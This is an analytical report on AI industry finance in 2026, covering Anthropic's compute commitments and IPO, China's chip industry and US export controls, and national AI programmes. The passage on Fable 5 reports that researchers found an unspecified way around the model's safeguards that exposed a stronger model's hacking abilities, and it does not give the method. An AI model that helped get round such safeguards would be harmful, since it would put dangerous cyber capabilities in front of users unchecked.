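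So far, customers have mainly used their flexible terms to buy more. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier were now spending around nine times as much. But the same terms would also let them cut spending quickly. The five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue, and Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of revenue came from customers who broke its rules, whom it may have to cut off.

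### If growth slows

Anthropic told investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments, and that it expects its growth rate to decline. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, equivalent to about $68 billion a year. At that rate, the $70.7 billion due for compute in the following twelve months would slightly exceed its revenue.

The rough calculation below compares Anthropic's cash with its spending from October 2026 to December 2030. It starts with the $131.9 billion Anthropic held in September and adds the $117.6 billion it raised in November from the public and its suppliers, before fees. It then subtracts the $451.6 billion of commitments and about $77 billion for other cash costs, assuming these stay at their third-quarter level of roughly $18 billion a year.

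| Average yearly revenue, October 2026 to December 2030 | Total revenue | Cash at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| $51 billion (a quarter below the third-quarter rate) | $216 billion | –$63 billion |
| $68 billion (third-quarter rate) | $288 billion | $9 billion |
| $81 billion (October rate) | $344 billion | $65 billion |
| $136 billion (twice the third-quarter rate) | $576 billion | $297 billion |

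On these assumptions, Anthropic could stop growing and still just meet its listed commitments until 2031. Its position is much stronger than the $900.9 billion total makes it look, in large part because of the November share sales. Without them, revenue at the third-quarter rate would leave Anthropic about $109 billion short.

The margin for error is small, however. The extra TPU capacity would cost roughly $94 billion to $113 billion before 2031 if Anthropic paid for it evenly, enough to turn the second and third rows negative. Cancelling the SpaceXAI contracts could offset some of this. The calculation excludes tax, interest and any new contracts, but a lab that signed no new contracts for four years would probably fall behind its rivals and lose revenue.

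Cutting research spending would help Anthropic less than it would help an ordinary company. Kahn puts the direct cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, when Anthropic's total compute bill was about $8.9 billion, which suggests that most of the compute went to developing models. If sales fell, Anthropic could stop a training run, but it would still owe Google or Amazon for the chips.

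### From private rounds to the stock market

Anthropic raised $124 million in its first large funding round, in 2021, and $108 billion in its three main rounds between September 2025 and May 2026. The table combines figures from Sacra, Bercea and *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Annualised revenue is a recent period's revenue scaled up to a year.

| Date | Money raised by Anthropic | Valuation | Annualised revenue | Valuation divided by revenue |
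|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | over $5 billion | up to 37 |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
| May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | $47 billion | 21 |
| November 2026, IPO and sale to suppliers | $117.6 billion | $1.5 trillion | $81 billion | 19 |

Each time, Anthropic sold about 7% to 8% of itself. Its valuation rose eightfold in fourteen months, but its revenue rose faster, so investors paid less per dollar of sales at every step. The $1.5 trillion figure includes shares that Anthropic has promised to staff and others. At the IPO price, the existing shares alone were worth $1.1 trillion.

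Besides venture firms, the investors in 2025 and 2026 included the Singaporean state funds GIC and Temasek, the Qatar Investment Authority, and large asset managers such as Fidelity and BlackRock.

On November 17, Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares in its IPO at $70 to $78 each, including some of its founders' shares, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The next day it sold 980 million at $83, for $81.3 billion. The banks then used their option to buy 147 million more, which brought the total to $93.5 billion, according to Anthropic. About $2 billion of this went to the co-founders for their own shares.

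In one sale, public investors supplied almost as much as SoftBank's Vision Fund raised for its entire portfolio at its first closing in 2017. Their money also has no end date, because a shareholder who wants to leave sells to another investor and Anthropic keeps the cash. That suits commitments that run to 2045 better than money from a venture fund with a ten-year life.

That market also lets earlier investors and staff sell their shares. Anthropic's rules allow these sales in stages. Staff and directors can sell up to 315 million shares on the first day of trading, and the last stage, which covers most of the co-founders' shares, comes by November 2027. If the share price holds up, Anthropic can sell more shares later or use them to pay employees.

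Public shareholders get less control than a venture investor usually expects. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust that Anthropic set up to protect its public mission elects most of the board. Buyers who paid $83 a share got about $9.70 of net tangible assets per share and paid the rest for profits that Anthropic has yet to make.

Investors were still eager to buy, and the first trade was at $111.50, 34% above the IPO price. If Anthropic had sold all its new shares to the public at that price, it would have raised about $31 billion more, nearly half of what it owes for compute in the following year.

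SpaceX had gone public in June at a higher valuation, $1.77 trillion, and raised $75 billion, or $86 billion including its banks' option to buy more shares. Its shareholders were investing in rockets as well as AI, so SpaceX is a less direct test than Anthropic of whether the public will fund a frontier lab. Tully notes that SpaceX's capital expenditure is growing fast.

A lab can still raise similar sums in private. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, according to Your AI Reference (2026), slightly more than Anthropic got from the public and its suppliers together. Nvidia provided about a quarter of that, close to the share that suppliers put into Anthropic in November. PitchBook calculated in June that Anthropic had 37 cents of annualised revenue for every dollar of capital, compared with 16 cents at OpenAI. OpenAI's ability to pay is harder to judge because it has not published accounts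 as detailed as Anthropic's.

### Companies that pay from their own business

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spend far more each year than any lab and pay for most of it from their existing businesses. Fortune reported in October that Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. That totals up to $740 billion, about 80% more than the roughly $410 billion that Tom's Hardware gives for 2025.

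Even these companies have begun to run short of spare cash. According to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026), building data centres has pushed free cash flow below zero at Alphabet and Meta. Both can still report large profits because accounting rules spread the cost of a data centre over the years it is in use, even though the companies pay for it during construction.

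The $3 trillion is Bloomberg's count of future spending that the four companies and Oracle had committed to by late October. It covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases, along with some items unrelated to AI. Because the leases can run for up to 30 years, the total is a poor guide to spending in any single year.

Adding Anthropic's $900.9 billion to it would also be wrong, because when Anthropic promises to rent capacity from Amazon, and Amazon promises to lease a building for that capacity, both promises depend on the same final customers. Sean calculates that Anthropic's $110 billion makes up about 19% of the $578 billion of future business that Amazon's cloud had under contract in September. A hyperscaler that looks well covered by its contracts can still depend on a few labs' continued sales.

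### Will revenue cover the spending?

The optimistic case for Anthropic requires far less growth than the company had in the past year. Anthropic owes about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. With another $18 billion a year for other costs, it would need average annual revenue of $135 billion to cover its spending without drawing on its cash. That is two-thirds above the October rate, and growth of a little over 20% a year would be enough. Revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter of 2026 alone. If Anthropic takes all the extra TPU capacity, the required average is about twice the October rate, which still looks within reach.

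This case assumes that customers will want the capacity when it arrives and that their use will grow faster than prices fall. Recent evidence mostly supports both assumptions. Anthropic estimates that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, yet revenue rose by $5.4 billion. It was also renting expensive capacity at short notice, which suggests that customers wanted more compute than it had, though some of that capacity may have gone to research.

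Sceptics can point to the fall in quarterly growth from 144% to 47% and to a drop in revenue per dollar of compute. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models had lost ground to OpenAI's during the quarter and expected growth to pick up again. Annualised revenue did rise by $10 billion in October. But if a few months with weaker models can slow growth that much, Anthropic's ability to pay in 2029 depends on keeping its models near the best through many more releases. OpenAI has cut its prices aggressively, and Chinese labs offer models that customers can download and run on other companies' servers. The pessimistic case assumes that these downloadable models become good enough for most work and that competition eliminates the profit on the rest.

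Anthropic would also have to earn more to reward shareholders than to pay its bills. If investors eventually value it at 25 times its yearly profit, which is common for a large technology company, it would need to earn about $60 billion a year after tax to be worth $1.5 trillion.

The spending is harder to justify for the industry as a whole. The four companies' $740 billion of capital expenditure needs to bring in about $150 billion a year to recover its cost, excluding electricity and staff. This assumes that 70% of the money goes on computing equipment and uses Epoch AI's yearly cost-recovery rates for servers and buildings. Anthropic's third-quarter compute bill is equivalent to $39 billion a year, and some of that goes to SpaceXAI and other suppliers outside the four companies. Anthropic, one of the two largest independent labs, could therefore cover at most about a quarter of the amount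 needed for a single year's capital expenditure, and the companies also built heavily in 2025.

The hyperscalers can reply that labs are only some of their customers, and that part of the $740 billion pays for ordinary cloud services or improves search and advertising, where AI may raise income without appearing as AI revenue. That is plausible, especially for Meta, which earns most of its income from advertising, but outsiders cannot easily check it because the companies do not publish the return on each kind of spending. Anthropic's accounts are good evidence that one lab can meet its obligations for several years, but they cannot establish that the companies building its data centres will earn back what they are spending.

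## 2014 to 2026: China builds its own version

China can't count on any of the main suppliers that US labs use, which are in the United States or in places that work closely with it. China has large cloud companies, capable labs and its own accelerator designers, and since 2014 its government has spent heavily on chipmaking, where it depends most on foreign suppliers. No other country outside the United States has tried to build so much of the supply chain at once. At the end of 2026 the best Chinese models were some months behind the best US ones, but China's most advanced chip factories were at least five years behind TSMC.

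### State money for chips

The National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, started in 2014. It buys shares in chip companies with the aim of selling them later at a profit, so it works more like a large venture fund than a grant programme. Its capital comes from the Ministry of Finance, state-owned companies and, most recently, state banks. The government has set up three of these funds.

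| Fund | Capital in yuan | Capital in dollars at the time |
|---|---|---|
| First, 2014 | 138.7 billion | about $22 billion |
| Second, 2019 | 204.2 billion | about $29 billion |
| Third, 2024 | 344 billion | about $47.5 billion |

The Big Fund's total of about $98 billion would cover a little over a year and a half of TSMC's spending on new capacity at its 2026 rate. This comparison understates Chinese support because it leaves out tax breaks, cheap loans and money from local governments. But TSMC's customers pay for its expansion every year, while the Big Fund has had to spread its money over many companies and more than a decade. The third fund is planned to last 15 years, which suits chip factories better than the ten years of a typical venture fund.

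Local governments have had mixed results. In 2017 the city of Hefei agreed to raise four-fifths of the 18 billion yuan for a memory-chip project that became CXMT, now China's largest maker of ordinary memory. Wuhan backed Hongxin Semiconductor, which planned to spend 128 billion yuan on an advanced factory and hired a former research chief of TSMC to run it. Hongxin ran out of money in 2020 and closed without going into production. At the national level, anti-corruption investigators detained several of the Big Fund's managers in 2022.

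A fund can survive failures like Hongxin if it also has a success like TSMC. The Big Fund is also meant to give China chip suppliers that no foreign government can cut off, and such a supplier may be worth having even if it loses money.

### Money for the labs

Foreign investors helped build China's internet companies. SoftBank and Yahoo backed Alibaba, and Sequoia's Chinese arm backed ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. By 2022, US venture investment in China had fallen to $1.3 billion, a ten-year low, according to the research firm Rhodium Group. The next year, Sequoia announced it would separate its Chinese business. Since January 2025, US rules have banned some American investments in Chinese companies that work on advanced chips and AI, and have required investors to report others.

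State-backed funds replaced part of this money, but on different terms. They often make founders promise to buy back the shares if the company fails to list on a stock market by a deadline, which leaves founders with much of the loss that venture investors normally accept. The government has recognised this problem, and in 2025 it launched a national venture fund with a 20-year life, which it hopes will draw in about 1 trillion yuan.

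Alibaba and Tencent, which run two of China's largest clouds, played the role that Microsoft, Amazon and Google played in the United States. In the year to March 2024, Alibaba paid about $800 million for roughly 36% of Moonshot, the lab that makes the Kimi models. Press reports said part of the investment came as credits for Alibaba's cloud, as with Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. Alibaba and Tencent also both backed Zhipu, now called Z.AI, and its rival MiniMax. ByteDance and Alibaba also develop their own leading models, which they pay for with money from their other businesses. DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised the industry in January 2025, was funded by its founder's hedge fund.

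Z.AI and MiniMax went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and raised about $560 million and $620 million respectively. Moore Threads, a Chinese designer of graphics chips, had raised $1.1 billion in Shanghai the month before, nearly as much as the two labs combined. Anthropic's IPO in November 2026 raised almost 80 times the two labs' total. China's independent labs would therefore have far less compute than Anthropic even if they could buy any chip they wanted.

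### What the United States restricts

On October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips, and the equipment to make them, to China. The rule covered chips that could both calculate and exchange data with other chips quickly. Nvidia slowed the connections between chips on its best models and sold them in China as the A800 and H800. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train V3, the model on which it built R1.

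The Bureau of Industry and Security closed this gap a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which dropped the connection test. The main limit now applied to a chip's total processing performance (TPP), which is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value it works on. An H100 can do nearly 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800, compared with a limit of 4,800. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China, with a TPP of about 2,400 but plenty of fast memory, which made it much better at running models than at training them.

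In December 2024 the bureau extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment. By then it was restricting finished chips as well as the parts and machines China would need to make replacements.

US policy on finished chips then reversed more than once. The government stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and agreed to allow them again in July. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* describes a larger concession in January 2026, when the government moved license applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100, so its TPP is nearly seven times the H20's.

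Exports must meet several conditions (Federal Register, 2026). Shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half of what the exporter ships for use in the United States. If Nvidia had supplied 300,000 H200s to US users, for example, it could send at most 150,000 to China and Macau. Because TSMC is short of wafers, the sales must not divert foundry capacity from US customers. The buyer must also prevent unauthorised people from using the chips remotely.

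In 2025 China's regulators also told large technology companies to stop buying some of the Nvidia chips that Washington still allowed. That October, Huang said Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. The US controls alone therefore don't explain why Chinese companies buy fewer Nvidia chips.

### Huawei's accelerators and SMIC's factories

Huawei, the telecoms and phone company, designs China's leading accelerators, called Ascend. Its nearest domestic rival is Cambricon. Huawei's chips are individually much weaker than Nvidia's, according to the two companies' published specifications. The Ascend figures come from the plan Huawei announced in September 2025.

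| | Huawei Ascend 950DT | Nvidia Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Planned or actual arrival | late 2026 | 2026 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 144 gigabytes | 288 gigabytes |
| Memory speed per second | 4 terabytes | 22 terabytes |
| 4-bit operations per second | 2 quadrillion | 35 quadrillion in training |

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its "supernode" for the older Ascend 910C links 384 accelerators closely enough for software to treat them as one machine. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that it has about 1.7 times the computing power of an Nvidia Grace Blackwell rack, which has 72 accelerators, but uses almost four times the electricity. Using more electricity to make up for weaker chips makes sense in China, which can add power stations more easily than advanced chip factories.

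Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 of the 910C supernodes by September 2026, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If each has the full 384 accelerators, 1,000 supernodes contain 384,000. By SemiAnalysis's figures, those 1,000 supernodes can do as much work as about 1,700 Grace Blackwell racks, which would need roughly a quarter of a gigawatt. By comparison, Anthropic's first Broadcom-backed order of Google's TPU systems is for more than one gigawatt.

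The deployments are also weak evidence of what Chinese factories can produce, because the processors could in principle all have come from TSMC in Taiwan. Each 910C contains two processor dies, so the 1,000 supernodes needed about 770,000 dies. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, reported in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million Ascend dies, which Huawei obtained through other companies despite US sanctions.

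That stock will run out, and Huawei's main alternative supplier is SMIC, China's largest foundry. SMIC can't buy EUV machines, because the Dutch government has never let ASML ship one to China. SMIC instead uses ASML's older 193-nanometre machines and exposes the same layer of a chip several times to make finer lines than one exposure could. Each extra step adds cost and another chance of misalignment. TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart, found a chip made with SMIC's 7-nanometre process in a Huawei phone in 2023. In a phone from late 2025, it found one made with a more advanced SMIC process, roughly comparable to 5 nanometres but less dense. TSMC began mass production at 5 nanometres in 2020.

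Yield, the share of chips that work, matters as much as how finely the circuits are printed. The Financial Times reported in early 2025 that about 40% of Huawei's newest AI chips worked, up from 20% a year before. If a wafer has room for 80 dies, a 40% yield provides 32 good ones, enough for 16 accelerators with two dies each. An 80% yield would provide enough for 32 accelerators, so SMIC could double Huawei's supply without buying another machine.

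Huawei doesn't publish its output, but Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that it planned to have up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026, including some from stock, enough for 800,000 two-die accelerators. Its product plans have since become more ambitious. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) gives the first quarter of 2027 for the Ascend 960DT and the third quarter for the 960PR. According to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026), the training version is three quarters ahead of the earlier schedule. That is evidence of progress in design, but Peddie also reports that Huawei admitted it can't make enough chips to meet demand.

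Memory may be the harder problem. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese manufacturer was producing HBM in volume in November 2026, even though CXMT and the flash-memory maker YMTC were thriving. Huawei ships accelerators with what it calls its own HBM but has not named the manufacturer, so outsiders can't tell whether the memory comes from a new Chinese production line that could grow or from a limited stock of foreign parts.

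| Stage | Main Chinese companies | Remaining foreign dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator design | Huawei, Cambricon | some of the most advanced design software |
| Processor wafers | SMIC | ASML's older lithography machines and some US and Japanese equipment |
| High-bandwidth memory | CXMT, not yet in volume | South Korean memory bought before the 2024 controls, and foreign tools |
| Packaging | JCET, Tongfu | some equipment and materials |

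Chinese equipment makers such as Naura and AMEC have done best in etching and thin-film deposition, where several foreign firms also compete. Lithography is still the largest gap. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine that could produce EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took about twelve years to go from its first prototypes to large-scale use in factories, although a follower knows the method works and can hire people who have done it before.

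### Computing at home and abroad

Alibaba said in February 2025 that it would spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, and later said it would spend more. The original plan averages under $18 billion a year, about a twelfth of what Amazon planned to spend in 2026. Huawei sells computing power as well as chips. TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) lists launch dates for Huawei's newest service of September 30 in China and November 30 in other countries. Foreign customers could then rent Ascend chips without importing them, as Chinese companies have done with Nvidia's.

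For a long time, Chinese companies could legally rent advanced chips abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). US controls covered companies headquartered in China wherever they operated, so a Chinese company needed a US licence to own an H100 in Malaysia, but not to rent one from a Malaysian data centre. The New York Times reported that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in the Malaysian state of Johor, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

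The arrangement gave Chinese labs newer chips and spared them the work of moving their software from CUDA to Huawei's equivalent. It also left them dependent on a legal interpretation that Washington could change.

### The rule of November 19, 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrowed that interpretation. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know a data centre will use the chips to provide a "significant" amount of computing to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The bureau will review applications case by case rather than ban such services outright.

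"Significant" means a combined TPP above 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s, each with a TPP of 15,800. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s, had a combined TPP of about 32 million, so even V3, a 2024 model trained unusually cheaply, would have needed nearly three times the limit. The limit allows fewer chips of each new generation, because newer chips have a higher TPP.

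The bureau adds up the capacity of linked sites, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting one system among several buildings. On this wording, a Chinese company might still rent smaller groups of chips at unconnected sites. That could be enough to run a model for users, who can be divided among sites, but a large training run needs its chips to exchange data constantly.

The licence requirement also applies if a data centre takes on a large Chinese customer after installing the chips. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The bureau exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or videos for users. The exemption matters to ByteDance and to Alibaba's online shops. A data-centre operator may find it hard to check that a customer uses the chips only for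 that purpose.

Another part of the rule makes it harder for chip designers in certain countries to persuade a foundry that their product isn't a restricted accelerator. TSMC's accidental supply of Ascend dies shows why the bureau cares about this. The rule also requires licences for chips sent to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, that the bureau considers likely to pass them on.

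A week later, a Reuters report in The Business Times cited people familiar with Moonshot who said the usual six months between its major releases could lengthen to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing. Reuters also reported that Z.AI had already missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and that the rule could push the launch into 2027. In the meantime, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and said a new design let it match models three to four times as large.

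The Moonshot forecast comes from unnamed people and assumes a complete loss of access, which case-by-case licensing may not cause. The lab may also find more capacity in China. But The Business Times reported that data centres in Asia had already begun to approach US customers to replace Chinese ones, and the rent for one of Nvidia's newer chips, the B300, fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. The 7% fall could have other causes, but it is what one would expect if Chinese renters were leaving.

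### How far behind the models are

Most comparisons measure "open-weight" models, which anyone can download, against closed ones that run only on their owner's servers. Most leading open-weight models are Chinese, so the gap between the two groups is a fair guide to the gap between the countries, although it leaves out China's closed models.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by finding the first public closed model that matched its score on a combined index. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 when the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level 64 days before Moonshot released the weights on November 4. By December 3 the gap was 93 days, since it grows daily until a better open model appears. The best US open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so Chinese labs led US labs in open-weight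 models by about three months.

The gap is larger by other measures. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index and averages the gap over several months, so a single strong release has less effect. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only computer-security skills, where Z.AI's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 tests and separates those with published questions from those with secret ones.

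| Measure | Gap |
|---|---|
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro at release | 2 months |
| Raschka, a month later | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla, length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | 4–6 months |
| Barry, computer security | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | 8–10 months |

The difference between public and private test results is a reason to doubt the smallest estimates. A lab can train a model, deliberately or by accident, on questions like those in a public test, which raises the model's score more than its general ability. Four to eight months is a more cautious estimate for late 2026 than Raschka's two or three, although some of the private-test results predate Kimi K3.1 Pro.

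It is unclear whether the gap is growing. *How far behind are open models?* finds that it was smallest around the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. But by Raschka's method, R1 was 130 days behind, twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro was at its release. Mozilla's figures also suggest that open models are catching up, with the length of task they can complete doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. All these comparisons leave out the stronger models that US labs have not released.

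The Chinese labs' success depends partly on US models. In distillation, a developer has a stronger model answer many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This takes much less computing than developing the same abilities from scratch. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) concludes that growing use of distillation could undercut the chip controls. Distillation also helps explain how a lab with far fewer chips can stay within a few months of the leading models but still behind them, since it needs a better model to copy. OpenAI and Anthropic have made distillation harder, and GLM-5.5's delay before the November rule was partly due to this rather than to a lack of chips.

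### Did the controls slow China or protect its suppliers?

Supporters of the controls argue that they have held back Chinese AI by limiting its compute. Critics argue that they gave Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, and that those customers' spending funded the development of a rival.

| | If the controls mainly slow China | If they mainly protect Chinese suppliers |
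|---|---|---|
| Gap in models | grows as new models need more compute | stays steady, then shrinks as domestic chips improve |
| What labs do | seek Nvidia chips wherever they can | move training to Huawei and Cambricon |
| Chinese chipmakers | stay short of machines and memory | turn higher sales into better chips and more output |
| If Washington allows more sales | labs speed up | domestic chipmakers lose orders |

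The labs' behaviour fits the first reading. They worked to rent Nvidia chips abroad, and Moonshot expects to slow down without them. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the tighter limits on chips and on access to US models as a threat to methods that Chinese developers have long relied on. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. After four years of controls, the gap is several months, which is smaller than many supporters hoped for. But nobody knows how large it would have been without the controls, which were never as tight as they looked because of the H800s and the overseas data centres.

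Chipmakers' sales fit the second. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, expected the two companies to dominate China's market for AI servers as Nvidia retreated, and analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expected Chinese designs to take nearly all of it. Cambricon's revenue in the first half of 2025 was more than 40 times that of a year earlier. But a large market share doesn't mean that demand is being met. If Chinese companies would have bought a million accelerators but can get only 500,000, a domestic supplier with 90% of sales has met less than half of the demand. Beijing also protected domestic chipmakers by pressing companies to avoid Nvidia chips, and might eventually have done so without any US controls.

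The best explanation for the evidence is that the controls have had both effects, but on different companies. They have reduced the labs' compute and sent orders to Huawei and Cambricon. Those orders have sped up design work but have not yet produced enough chips to replace what the labs lost. Money can speed up design within a year or two, but progress has taken much longer in lithography and HBM, where the concentration that Akimitsu measured leaves China with few or no alternative suppliers. For the next few years, the harm to the labs will therefore probably outweigh the benefit to the chipmakers. That could reverse around the end of the decade if SMIC raises its yields and a Chinese company starts to make HBM in volume.

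The shortage of capital makes the labs harder to judge. Z.AI and MiniMax together raised less in their IPOs than Anthropic spends on compute in two weeks, so they would probably have trailed the US labs anyway. ByteDance and Alibaba are a better test because they can afford far more chips than they can get. The test for Moonshot will be whether it releases a major successor to Kimi K3.1 Pro by about May 2027, which would keep it on its six-month release cycle through the first months of the new rule.

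## 2023 to 2026: what other countries have tried

US export controls on China cover chips and the machines that make them. In June 2026 the US government applied the same body of law to a finished AI model, and customers in allied countries lost access without warning. Many governments had been funding their own AI projects since about 2023 to protect sensitive data, help local industry or serve languages that US labs neglected. The June order showed them that depending on a foreign lab could also mean suddenly losing access to its models.

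### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners for cyber-defence. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards. Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

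The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, the workaround gave access to the full hacking abilities of the stronger model. Anthropic disputes this and says several older, weaker models could find the same software flaws. It nevertheless added a filter that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases.

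On June 26 the department let a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again, Fortune (2026) reported. It lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, according to a letter from the Commerce Secretary that DW described. Fable 5 returned the next day.

The legal basis was new and uncertain. Commerce used an "is informed" notice, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether answering a user's prompt exports anything, because the user never receives the model. Commerce had long treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, which is also why Chinese companies could rent chips abroad until November. Rozenshtein calls the authority "plausible". One company sued on June 23, a week before the controls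 ended.

*Sovereign by necessity?*, an August 2026 paper by Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey, examines the consequences for other countries. It points out that customers who used the models through other companies' clouds lost access at the same moment, because the order bound the models' supplier. Contracts with several clouds therefore gave no protection, and most customers had no legal claim for the interruption. At first, the order made no exception for allies. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight.

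Christakis replies in *The Anthropic episode* that nobody should read the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. He is probably right about the intention, since Americans lost access too, but Woodward and Rogoyski's argument doesn't depend on intention. They compare AI models with GPS, the US satellite navigation system. Washington degraded the civilian signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis, and that possibility helped persuade Europe to build its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance.

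CEPA, a US think tank, wrote that European and Asian customers were now looking for less erratic suppliers. Anthropic's total sales show little sign of this. They grew by 47% in the quarter that began on the day Fable 5 returned, though the total could hide losses in particular countries. Governments were already trying Chinese models. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) found that national AI projects in six countries were built on Chinese models by mid-2026, compared with almost none before 2025.

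### How much of the money became computers

CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* tracks 184 government-backed projects outside the usual commercial market. About 59% involve infrastructure such as data centres, and 32% involve models. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the investment that governments have disclosed.

These totals mix political promises, signed contracts and money already spent, so they are a poor guide to computing power. Abu Dhabi's government cloud, for example, has a listed budget of $3.54 billion and more than 4,000 Nvidia GPUs. The French lab Mistral borrowed $830 million to buy 13,800 GPUs, or about $60,000 per GPU. At that price, Abu Dhabi's GPUs would cost around $240 million, or 7% of the listed budget. Most of the rest presumably pays for software, services and other equipment.

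The table lists what each country promised separately from the results. The figures for Britain, Japan, South Korea and India date from mid-2025 to early 2026, so more of their equipment may be running now.

| Programme | Promised | Spent or approved | In operation | Who owns the chips and cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU gigafactories | over €30 billion, about €10 billion of it public | no construction contracts | nothing | the winning consortia |
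| Mistral | €4 billion for data centres | $830 million loan for the first site's GPUs | one site near Paris | Mistral |
| UK public computing | up to £2 billion | £225 million for Isambard-AI | 5,448 Nvidia chips in Bristol | a public university |
| UAE | a 5-gigawatt campus | reportedly $148 billion on AI at home and abroad since 2024 | over 4,000 GPUs in Abu Dhabi's government cloud, plus Microsoft's own | the local group G42, Oracle and Microsoft |
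| Japan's Rapidus | about ¥2.9 trillion of public money | about ¥1.7 trillion | a pilot line | Rapidus |
| South Korea | about ₩30 trillion for AI from a state-backed growth fund | ₩1.46 trillion for about 13,000 GPUs | these GPUs, arriving in stages | the state, with Korean cloud companies as operators |
| India | ₹103.7 billion | ₹8 billion expected for 2025–26 | over 38,000 GPUs | private cloud companies in India |

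### The EU's gigafactories

The European Union plans up to seven "AI gigafactories", very large data centres for training and running models. The EU and its member states will commit to buying computing time, and the consortia chosen to build the centres will raise the rest of the money from investors, who can rely on that commitment. Neoclouds borrow against long contracts with AI labs in the same way, but here the first customer is a group of governments.

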